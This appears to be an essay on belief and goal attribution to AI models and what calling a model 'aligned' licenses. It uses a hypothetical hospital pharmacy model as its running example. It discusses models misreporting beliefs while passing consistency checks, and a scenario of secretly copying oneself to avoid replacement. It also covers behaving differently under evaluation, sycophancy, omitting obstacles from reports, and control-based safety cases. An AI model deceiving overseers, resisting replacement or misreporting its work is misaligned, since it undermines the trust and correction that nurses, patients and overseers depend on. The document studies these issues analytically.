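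This result can tell us only so much about any one model. Any competent reader of the same charts would rank the patients in a similar order, so a good part of the number may reflect the patients rather than the model. The ranking can still count as a belief, since Dennett tells observers to expect beliefs that follow the evidence. But it may tell us little about how models differ, and those differences matter more for conduct than for knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in which subjects models find hard is specific to the individual model, compared with about 97% in evaluations of how models act on policies as agents.

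### What the stated probability leaves out

If a stated probability measured a model's belief well enough, the hospital could skip the 16 questions and just ask the model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test stated probabilities more strictly in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model says that every patient in two groups has a 30% chance of heart disease, but in a separate conversation it diagnoses heart disease only in the first group. If heart disease turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probabilities left out. A decision-maker whose stated probabilities were its beliefs would not show this pattern, whatever its goals, so the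 test requires no assumptions about what the model's goals are.

The study tested four models, counting GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and GPT-5 with very little as separate models, on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but by widely varying amounts. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, but Llama's did not on the fever cases.

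The gap is real, but for the strongest models it is probably small enough that their stated probabilities are still useful. Passing the test wouldn't prove honesty, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass by acting consistently with the misreport wherever anyone checks.

### Beliefs that change with the conversation

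In these experiments, the model answered each question with little in its context besides the case. Outside experiments, conversations are long, and users tell models many things about themselves.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Afterward it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The paper compares this with prompts from MASK, an honesty test that often gives the model a fictional role, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. With those prompts, one message telling Gemini to stop roleplaying and describe itself nearly always got it to give its real identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the lasting effect either. The paper concludes that the plain Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed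 about itself, while MASK had only given it a role. The belief we attribute to Gemini therefore affects whether we classify the same false statement as a lie, role-play or an honest mistake.

Longer conversations have similar effects without anyone assigning a role. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts arguing for the opposing side. The models' behavior changed along with their stated beliefs.

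I don't think these results show that attributing beliefs is a mistake. A pharmacist's beliefs also change after a new lab result or a talk with a persuasive colleague, and someone who knows what the pharmacist has read and heard can still predict what the pharmacist will do. In practice, this means the observer has to know the model's conversation. If each test order came in a fresh conversation, the hospital learned only what the model believes at the start of one. A model that handles a whole day's orders in a single conversation may believe something else by the evening, and the test record would not show this.

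### Whose belief is it?

If a model's beliefs depend on the conversation, perhaps the conversation has the beliefs rather than the model. Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman prefer to attribute beliefs to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder made the question measurable by asking at which level knowing one answer helps most in predicting another.

In one experiment, a model reasoned in writing about one patient's case five separate times, without committing to a number. For each piece of reasoning, the model was then asked five separate times for a probability, which gave 25 answers. If the belief belonged only to the model's fixed settings (its weights), answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than answers that didn't. If it belonged only to the conversation, answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be identical. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted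 for about half of the variation.

Smolin and Wilder then checked whether this carried over to decisions. They predicted a model's decisions from its probability reports, and its reports from its decisions. Predictions were better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same piece of reasoning, but they were still reasonably good when the two came from different pieces of reasoning about the same case. Attributing a belief to the pharmacy's model can therefore help predict how it treats patients with failing kidneys in general, but reading a conversation already under way is a better way to predict the next order in it.

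This part of the study used only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases per domain. The weaker model is much less capable than one a hospital would buy today. We don't know whether stronger models vary less from one piece of reasoning to the next.

The Qwen experiment suggests that a persona, the character a model takes on, is a third candidate, since one sentence in the prompt was enough to set a belief that Gemini then kept through a whole conversation. Personas also seem to carry goals, though loosely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to adopt a persona gave models distinguishable broad priorities, but their exact expression varied between models and between games.

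### Answers about conduct, and conduct

Even the "decisions" about kidney tests in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were answers to multiple-choice questions, and no real patient was tested because of them. The experiment showed only that a model's answers predict its other answers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, think there is a large gap between a model's questionnaire answers and what it does as an agent. In one example, a model is told in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. The same model working as an agent would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and, among them, an email about a new model version. Nobody would tell it that this was a decision about its own survival or offer it "copy yourself" as an option.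 The agent also acts over many steps, sees the results, and does more processing between steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

A questionnaire about conduct also relies on the model to predict its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between what a model said it would do, given only a description of a situation, and what it did. Bigger models were better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but no better at telling which tendencies were their own. Training a model on records of its own behavior could improve its self-predictions, but it also changed the behavior.

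Asking the model how likely it is that a patient's kidneys are failing is probably a good way for the hospital to find out what it will do with that patient's order. Asking whether it would ever release an unsafe dose to get a signature is a different kind of question from the ones Smolin and Wilder asked, and the answer is probably not a good guide to what the model will do.

### From beliefs to goals

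Smolin and Wilder mostly supplied the goals themselves, by stating in the instructions the penalty for a missed diagnosis or the payoff of a bet, so they had only the beliefs to infer. They also studied only single decisions, a limit they leave for later work to go beyond. The hospital is worried about the opposite case, where the model's beliefs about insulin are accurate but nobody knows its goals.

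Models have consistent preferences in the sense that they predictably choose some things over others. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect equivalent to choosing the other question about six times in seven. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

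Whether a model's preference counts as a desire depends on what it predicts besides the model's choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models' preferences didn't predict the quality of their work. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking for each model. The rankings predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to 94% of the time. Then the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Zhou and Ackerman told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high for half of the pieces and low for the other half. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

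The models could have done better work. When the prompt simply urged them to try hard, judges preferred the result 77% of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case they would have had no reason to work harder for the reward. Their work did get worse when the outcome was plainly harmful, but that might be a trained reaction to harmful wording, so it doesn't settle whether they took the offer seriously.

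Under Bennett's unity condition, attributing a desire should connect behaviors that otherwise have nothing in common. Attributing to a model a preference for saving lives in country A connected its choices with one another, but not with anything else Zhou and Ackerman measured. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* similarly reports that preferences measured with dedicated questions did not consistently account for how models played strategic games.

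### Measuring how hard a model tries

When a model has been given a goal, we can ask how much of its ability it puts into reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness this way:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Say a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimeters, its abilities would allow 19, and it builds 18. It gains 3 of the 4 centimeters its abilities allow over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 3/4. A clumsy model can therefore score 1 if it uses its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues estimated what the model could do by testing each part of the job separately, such as measuring a block with a noisy ruler.

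Every language model tested in spring 2025 took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job, such as building a tall tower, than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling models to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in about the same order across different tasks, which suggests that this is a fairly stable trait. These models are old now, and the figures shouldn't be taken as a description of current ones. Still, an interpreter can be right that a model wants the tower to be tall and, on that basis, predict more measurements than the model takes.

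Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids much like the triangle's. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to how well the model found the goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. An observer who attributed only the assigned goal to the model would have predicted nearly all of its moves, but not those toward the key. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that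 map.

An agent's goal may change over a long task. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift tested agents managing a simulated stock portfolio and found that all of them drifted from the assigned goal to some degree under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. When told to maximize profit, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to that goal for 30 steps, despite later messages and news pressing it to favor low emissions.

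The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio halfway. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In another version, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

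Almost all the models in that last experiment pursued one of the two goals nearly perfectly instead of compromising, so anyone who knew which goal a model had could have predicted its next ten steps very well. But it was hard to know which goal a model had, because the instructions were the better guide for some models and the history for others. A model could also pick up a goal from a history that another model had written. If the pharmacy replaces its model during a drug shortage and gives the new one the old one's notes, the new model may adopt the old one's goals.

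The closest thing to a direct test of goal attribution is a remark in *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. *Trilemma* defends words like "deceive" on the ground that inferring an agent's goal from the first half of a run makes it possible to forecast the second half far better. The paper reports that this usually held in its experiments, but gives no figure for the improvement. It adds that it is often hard to establish whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment.

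The hospital would want that figure for its own model. One person could read the first half of each day's orders, decide whether the model seems to want safety or signatures, and forecast the second half. A colleague would forecast the same orders from the model's past rate of holds, without mentioning goals. The first forecaster would have to infer the model's goal from the orders, whereas the researchers in the trading and tower experiments already knew the goal because they had assigned it.

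## What does it mean to treat "aligned" as a license to rely on a model?

On the license reading, when a company calls the model it sold aligned, the claim mostly means that the company gives nurses permission to rely on the model and will answer for that permission. A colleague who forecasts the model's next release or hold risks only embarrassment, but the company takes on more because nurses will act on the company's word.

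The reading draws heavily on three American pragmatists, Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, who tied the truth of a belief to what happens when people act on it and keep investigating. In the standard history, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Peirce proposed the theory, James popularized it, and Dewey recast truth as "warranted assertibility". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) warns that people often blur the differences between them. Those differences matter to the hospital because the three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

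### Three pragmatist accounts of one clean record

Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), treated a belief as a habit of action. On his account, two beliefs differ only if they could lead people to act differently in some possible situation, "no matter how improbable". To make a concept clear, we work out what practical effects we expect the thing to have, and those effects are the whole of the concept. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances won't scratch it.

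By this rule, "the model wants patients safe" and "the model wants a signature" are different beliefs, because a nurse who held the second would double-check the order for the patient whose kidneys failed overnight. They differ no matter how rare such orders are.

Peirce explained truth with the example of scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves their method. He defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", where "fated" means only that it is sure to happen. The whole human race could be wrong for as long as it lasted, because truth depends on where investigation would lead if people carried it far enough. On this definition, the 3,000 results are an early stage of investigating the model, and the company's sentence is true if everyone who went on investigating,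 with more orders, stranger charts and tools that read the model's internal activity, would end up agreeing with it.

James, in *Pragmatism* (1907), put more weight on what a belief does for the people who hold it, and called the true whatever proves to be "good in the way of belief". If somebody lost and starving in the woods follows a cow path because they expect a house at the end, the belief is true in that it leads them to the house. Most beliefs are never checked this way. We call the thing on the wall a clock without opening it. James compared such beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them, provided that somebody somewhere has done the verifying.

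The word "aligned" probably circulates in a hospital in much the same way. A nurse takes it from the head pharmacist, who took it from the company's report, which relies on an engineer who ran 3,000 orders through the model. James added that things come in kinds, so people who have checked one specimen feel free to apply the result to others. That reasoning would extend the engineer's result to tomorrow's tenfold overdose, but it's much less clear that a shortage rule is the same kind of thing as a ward order.

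Dewey avoided the word "truth" almost entirely. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of Dewey, the index of his 527-page *Logic* has a single reference to it and otherwise sends the reader to "assertibility". *Warranted Assertibility*, a reference entry on the term, defines an assertion as warranted when it is adequately justified, in the circumstances, by the evidence behind it and by how reliably it guides people.

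Dewey's *Logic* (1938) describes inquiry as starting when a situation becomes unsettled and ending when people can act again. Dewey thought no settlement is final, because each one creates conditions that unsettle something else. Once the hospital trusts the model with ward orders, for example, its pharmacists may read charts less carefully, which gives the hospital a new problem to investigate. He also thought habits work to the extent that present conditions resemble the ones that formed them, or that the habits can adapt. Habits formed by mechanical repetition, as in much school and factory work, appear only under the artificial conditions that produced them. Dewey was writing about living things, but the same concern applies to a model that has processed 3,000 tidy orders and no telephone calls.

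Suppose that on its fortieth day on the ward, the model releases a normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the pharmacy finds that it would do so every time. A follower of Peirce would conclude that "aligned over the ward" was false from the first day, no matter who believed it. James described theories that people later gave up, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, as both true "within those borders of experience" and absolutely false. A follower of Dewey could say that the company was warranted in its assertion on day one and lost that warrant on day forty. For the nurses on day twenty, Peirce's verdict is the most useful of the three, since they were already relying on something false.

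### A useful belief can be false

Russell, in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), summarized James's view as "A truth is anything which it pays to believe". He objected that a belief can be useful and still be false. The belief that other people exist might always work, and make everyone who holds it happier, even if only one person existed. A lonely person wants there to be other people, and won't be comforted to learn that believing in them is useful.

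Russell thought that pragmatists had confused a criterion with a meaning. We look in the catalogue to find out whether a library has a book, but when we say that the library has it, we mean that it is on the shelves, and we would mean this even if the catalogue had no mistakes. In the same way, the pharmacist consults the test record to decide whether the model is aligned, but the claim that it is aligned is about what it will do with an order that isn't in the record.

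The belief that the model is aligned could be useful but false if it saved the pharmacists thousands of hours in a year when, by luck, no patient's kidneys failed overnight. Russell also doubted that usefulness is a convenient test, because it is often harder to tell whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. To judge whether this belief is useful, the hospital would have to weigh the hours saved against delayed doses and less alert pharmacists. It could check whether the belief is true far more easily, by showing the model the chart with the lab result on the back page. Still, Russell conceded that there seem to be few cases, if any, in which believing something false is clearly useful.

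James had already complained that critics gave his words the silliest meaning they could find. For him, a theory works only if it fits both earlier truths and new facts, and what is true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole". So he could deny that the lucky year made the hospital's belief true. This answer seems right, but it brings him close to Peirce, because the belief's truth now depends on cases nobody has met yet.

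That is why Peirce's version makes "aligned" a stronger claim than "has worked so far". "The model has made no bad releases in 3,000 orders" covers a finite list, so nothing that happens later can make it false. "The model is aligned over the ward" also covers orders nobody has seen, so the company can be wrong about it while the record is still clean. This claim is harder to justify, but a nurse needs it because tonight's dose is not among the 3,000 orders.

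Peirce's own essay raises a difficulty, though. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878 he thought it would not be false to call that diamond soft. It would be a clumsy way of arranging the facts, but what would have happened in circumstances that never arose was not a question of fact. By that reasoning, if the hospital retired its model before a kidney order came in, nobody could say that the company had been wrong to call it aligned. Peirce later changed his mind. In "Issues of Pragmaticism" (1905), he held that what the diamond would have done is real, and that the question is whether somebody would have been wise to act in a way that depended on its resisting a scratch. The license reading requires this later view, because reliance depends on what the model *would* do.

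One part of Russell's objection survives. Suppose one model aims at signatures and another aims at safety, but they would never act differently in any possible order. Someone who takes the inner-fact reading would insist that one of them is misaligned. Peirce would see no difference between them. He thought it foolish of Catholics and Protestants to believe they disagreed about whether the communion wine becomes blood if they agreed about all its sensible effects, "here and hereafter".

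### Tickets and their issuers

Pragmatist accounts of truth apply to every belief, but Gilbert Ryle gave a more specific account of statements like "sugar is soluble", which describe what a thing is disposed to do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he compared a scientific law to an "inference ticket", a kind of season ticket that licenses its holder to move from one factual statement to another. "This sugar is soluble" works similarly for a single lump, letting anyone who accepts it infer "the lump is dissolving" from "the lump is in the tea". On Ryle's view, someone who calls the sugar soluble isn't reporting a hidden event inside it.

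Ryle extended this idea to statements about minds. If the head pharmacist accepts that the model is careful about patients, the pharmacist is entitled to go from "this order is for ten times the usual dose" to "the model will hold it", without claiming anything about what is happening inside the model.

The obvious objection is that a license to rely on a model is worth having only if the model behaves as the license implies. David Armstrong argued in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that a disposition must have a basis in the thing that has it. Sugar dissolves because of its structure, and a lump that never gets wet has that structure too. Likewise, something in the model's settings must explain why it holds overdoses. A defender of the license reading can accept this. The settings explain why the permission is a good one to give, but the company can give it, and nurses can understand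 it, without knowing anything about the settings.

Ryle's ticket also has no issuer to go back to when it turns out to be worthless. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) supplies one. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts a claim undertakes a commitment to accept what follows from it and to justify it if challenged. The speaker also authorizes hearers to repeat the claim and to refer challenges back to the speaker. A speaker can, however, be committed to a claim without being entitled to it.

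Suppose a doctor on the ward asks a nurse why nobody recalculated a dose. The nurse answers that the company called the model aligned for this work, which passes the question to the company. The company then has to produce its test results or withdraw the claim. If it already knows that the model releases normal doses to patients with failing kidneys, it isn't entitled to the claim, because Brandom counts two claims as incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

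Brandom held that every assertion, including "the insulin is in the fridge", gives hearers permission to rely on it, so this permission can't be what sets "aligned" apart. The license reading adds that calling a model aligned is also *about* permission to rely. Someone who says the insulin is in the fridge is talking about insulin, and the hearer's permission to look there is a by-product.

### Plus, quus and the signing pharmacist

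There may be a more radical reason to explain "aligned" by what it permits, namely that there is no fact for it to report. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument of this kind. Imagine somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", where

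x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All their past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, and the skeptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus. The person may cite any fact about themselves, including anything that has ever gone through their mind. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give the values of some other function, but we still want to say that they meant addition and got it wrong.

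"Safe for the patient" and "what a pharmacist would sign" are like plus and quus, since they agree on all 3,000 orders and differ on later ones. But the hospital only lacks evidence, and it can get more by running the kidney order. Kripke's skeptic would still have a question afterward. If the model releases the dose, was it following the pharmacist standard, or was it following the safety standard and missing the lab result? Kripke argued that a machine's program doesn't settle such questions, because machines malfunction, and what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. Applying that test to the hospital's model would prove too much. Its developer intended patient safety, so every unsafe release would be a malfunction, and every well-meaning developer would automatically have an aligned model.

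Kripke also set out a "skeptical solution", which he attributed to Wittgenstein but did not endorse. It replaces truth conditions, which describe what the world must be like for "Jones means plus" to be true, with an account of when people are justified in asserting the sentence and what use the assertion is to them. They may say that Jones means plus as long as his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop saying it if his answers become bizarre. Until then, they treat him as someone they can deal with, like a grocer they trust to count out five apples.

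In the hospital example, the pharmacists may call the model aligned while it agrees with them, and calling it aligned allows it to be used on the ward. On this version of the license reading, only their agreement justifies the license, which is dangerous because a model whose goal was to get their signature would also agree with them. The hospital would do better to compare the model with what pharmacists conclude *after* they have seen the lab page and heard how the patient did. The pharmacist who signed the kidney order at midnight, for example, would refuse it the next morning. This change brings the condition for calling the model aligned closer to Peirce's, because it depends on what people would think after investigating further.

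### The license written out

The parts of the license can now go into one form:

A speaker who calls a model aligned permits certain hearers to rely on a particular version of it, for a given purpose and domain, up to given stakes. The permission rests on some backing and lasts until a certain event happens. If someone challenges the permission, the speaker must justify or withdraw it.

In practice, developers usually leave several of these blank. OpenAI's invitation to "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment" is a good test because it gives fairly clear permission to rely on the model.

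| Part of the license | The company's license for the ward | OpenAI's sentence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The company that sold the model | OpenAI |
| Hearers | Nurses and pharmacists at this hospital | Astra's users |
| Version | The one that took the 3,000-order test | GPT-6 Astra |
| Purpose | Releasing or holding insulin orders | "Tasks" |
| Domain | Ward orders under the current dosing rules | None given |
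| Stakes | One patient's dose at a time, with glucose checks afterward | None given |
| Backing | 3,000 orders and no bad releases | Results elsewhere, mainly on hacking and coding tasks |
| Voided by | A new version, new dosing rules, an unexplained bad release, or signs that the model treats test orders differently | Nothing given |

Filled in from what OpenAI published about its tests and monitoring, the sentence might read, "OpenAI permits Astra's users to supervise it less closely than they supervised GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding work like the 54,000 tasks in its simulation, while OpenAI's classifiers are running." OpenAI might reject this reconstruction, which is much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover insulin, and it doesn't carry over to GPT-6.2, which was more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The word "greater" also only compares Astra with Sol,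 so users who shouldn't have trusted Sol with a task at all learn little from hearing that Astra is better. The form leaves room for the separate question of how the stakes should change the backing a speaker needs, but doesn't answer it.

OpenAI is answerable in the sense that it owes users a justification or a retraction. Whether it also owes them money depends on contracts and courts. Dewey would add that a speaker doesn't fully control what the license covers. He wrote that even after judges agree on the definition of a legal word, what people go on to do with the word settles its meaning. If nurses everywhere stop checking doses when they hear "aligned", a definition in OpenAI's documentation won't undo that.

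The license reading of "aligned" combines ideas from several philosophers, none of whom held the whole view. Peirce required a claim to hold up in cases nobody has met, but he made truth independent of what any particular speaker permits. James described beliefs as circulating on credit, and Dewey tied warrant to a set of circumstances. Ryle contributed the idea of a ticket, and Brandom the idea of a speaker who is answerable for a claim. Kripke only expounded the thought that conditions for justified assertion might be all there is to meaning. The license reading therefore needs its own arguments and can't rely on these philosophers' authority.

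### Adequate models and safety cases

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with scientific models, such as climate simulations. Wendy Parker's "Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View" (2020) argues that scientists should judge such models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, not simply by how accurately they represent the world. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a subway map that distorts distances can be adequate for choosing a train but not for deciding whether to walk.

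Parker's view therefore has room for most parts of the license, including the user, the purpose and the domain, but it has no speaker. A map can be adequate for choosing trains even if nobody has recommended it, and a company can license reliance on a model that is not adequate. Adequacy is thus a natural standard for judging a license. An agent may be harder to judge by this standard than a simulation such as a climate model, because the agent might behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated.

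Engineers have a more formal practice, the safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and compare the established practice with the safety cases that AI researchers have begun to write. People writing a traditional safety case first identify hazards, then record what they did to remove or reduce each one, and keep the document up to date until the system goes out of use. Some risk always remains, and a particular person or body, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it.

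This covers nearly every part of the license and usefully adds that the backing has to be an *argument*. "No bad releases in 3,000 orders" is evidence, but somebody still has to explain why it bears on the ward. Feakins and colleagues criticize an AI safety case sketch for putting evidence directly under a claim with no reasoning to connect them. They also object that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

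The hospital's clean record shows only that nothing has gone wrong so far. A fuller safety case would also cover how the developer trained the model. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The hospital might recognize this tendency if its model drafts insulin orders to get the pharmacist's signature, which could harm patients. Feakins and colleagues use sycophancy as an example of a risk that an owner might knowingly accept. If the hospital's director accepts it for ward orders, the safety case should record it under the director's name, so that nobody later mistakes it for a risk that the company had ruled out.

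But safety cases also show that "aligned" must mean more than permission to rely on a model. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case based on AI control, which means arranging safeguards so that a model can't do much harm even if its goals are bad. A hospital could have an excellent case of that kind for a model it deeply distrusts, with a pharmacist checking every release, and nobody would call the model aligned. So the license reading should cover only precautions against the model's goals, such as checking whether it is hiding something. Calling a model aligned permits others to drop those precautions, but not precautions against honest mistakes. Nurses who stop recalculating doses are also relying on the model's competence, and they need a separate permission for that.

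### "If the model is aligned, remove the pharmacist"

At a budget meeting, a director says, "If the model is aligned, the hospital can remove the pharmacist." The director hasn't permitted anyone to rely on the model, and may even think it is terrible. Yet "aligned" has to mean the same here as it does in the company's statement that the model is aligned. Otherwise nobody could conclude from the two statements that the hospital can remove the pharmacist.

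Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1960s against philosophers who thought that calling something good is just commending it. He credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying point that a speaker can assert a thought at one time and merely consider the same thought at another. The objection is a problem for any theory that equates a word's meaning with an act people perform in using it.

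The simplest good reply separates what "the model is aligned" means from what someone does by saying it. The sentence means that the model is adequate, in Parker's sense, for reliance within certain limits, as far as its goals are concerned. The company asserts this and so grants a license, while the director only supposes it. But the sentence can then be true or false, so "aligned" reports a fact after all. That fact concerns what would happen if people relied on the model, and the model's goals matter only through their effect on that.

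Brandom would avoid this problem by explaining content itself through reasoning. On his account, to know what "aligned" means is to know what would entitle somebody to say it, what they would then be committed to, and what it rules out. The word "if" lets the director openly state the step of reasoning from the license to the removal without holding the license. Philosophers still disagree about whether an account like this can handle every construction, such as "nobody knows whether the model is aligned".

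The director's sentence also has a practical fault if it refers to the company's license. On the ward, the model holds doubtful orders for a person to review. If that review is a condition of the license, the hospital voids the license by removing the pharmacist, and so can't use it to justify the removal.

### "We thought it was aligned, but it was not"

After the release on day forty, the hospital's safety committee writes, "We thought the model was aligned, but it was not." If calling the model aligned only gave permission to rely on it, this would be an odd thing to write, because the company did give that permission. A driver whose license is revoked doesn't say, "I thought I had one, but I never did." The committee seems to mean that the model was already not aligned on day ten.

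Dewey's vocabulary allows only a weak answer here, that the committee had warrant and has now lost it. The committee plainly means more than that, because the model would have released that dose even on day ten, when everybody had warrant.

James gives a better answer. He held that when new experience leads people to judge the past, what they say "*was* true, even tho no past thinker had been led there". So on day forty the committee can truly say that the model was not aligned on day ten. But suppose the hospital had replaced the model on day thirty and nobody had ever looked back. No later experience would have led anyone to that judgment, yet the model still seems to have been unsafe with such patients. Peirce's later view of the diamond covers this case, because it implies that there is a real fact about what the model would have done, whether or not an order ever tested it.

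The committee's sentence makes sense if we keep the act separate from the content. An engineer who certifies a bridge for ten tons and later finds a crack dating from its construction will withdraw the certificate and admit that the bridge was never good for ten tons. The committee is likewise withdrawing its license, and the second half of its sentence corrects the license's content. No such correction is needed when a license is withdrawn because circumstances have changed. If the hospital adopts new dosing rules, the company may write, "The model was aligned for this work, and we no longer claim that it is." The company then owes the nurses prompt notice. If the license was bad from the start, the company also owes them an explanation of how the test missed the problem.

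One version of the committee's sentence is hard to treat this way. Suppose investigators examine the model's internal activity and find strong evidence that it has wanted signatures all along. Suppose also that the ward's software catches every patient with failing kidneys before the model sees the order, and that no other order within the license would have come out differently. On the inner-fact reading, the model was never aligned. A defender of the license reading has to say that the permission for the ward was a good one and remains good as long as the software works. Most people would probably side with the committee. The defender can still recommend the license as a more useful thing for developers to state, but in this case the license isn't what people ordinarily mean by "aligned".

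## How far does a clean test record support reliance on similar cases?

To use its model on the ward, the hospital has to infer from the 3,000 orders it has seen how the model will handle orders it hasn't. This is much easier if the new orders arise in the same way as the old ones. Statisticians can then calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate, even if they don't know whether its goal is to keep patients safe or to get signatures.

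### What "similar" has to mean

Suppose for now that the pharmacy picked its 3,000 test orders at random from everything the ward's doctors wrote. The limit depends on three assumptions:

1. Each test order was an independent draw from the same population of orders that the model will handle on the ward.
2. The model doesn't change between the test and the ward, and neither do its instructions or the software around it.
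3. Whoever scored the test would have noticed a bad release.

The first assumption fails if the 3,000 orders came from only 300 patients. A model that misreads a patient's chart will probably misread it every time, so the strength of the evidence is closer to that of 300 orders. The population also has to include everything the model sees along with the order. If the test charts were unusually complete, they came from a different population than the charts the model will see in use.

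To make the second assumption checkable, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the model's exact version, settings and instructions, since even small changes to a prompt can alter the results.

The third is probably the hardest for the hospital to meet. Suppose one of the 3,000 orders was for a patient whose kidneys had failed overnight, and the model released it. If the pharmacist who scored the test never opened the lab result, the pharmacy would have counted that error as a correct release.

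A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the population of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts from distributions they could specify exactly, then estimated how often models would respond at extreme length. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution, and the researchers warn against reading them as how often the behavior occurs in real use.

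### Three thousand orders and no bad releases

Let p be the chance that the model makes a bad release on an order from the ward. The chance that it gets through n orders without one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. We can ask how high p would have to be for a clean test to be a fluke that happens only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

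p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 orders, p is about 0.001, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the model makes a bad release on fewer than 0.1% of orders. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 0.1%, a test like this one would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

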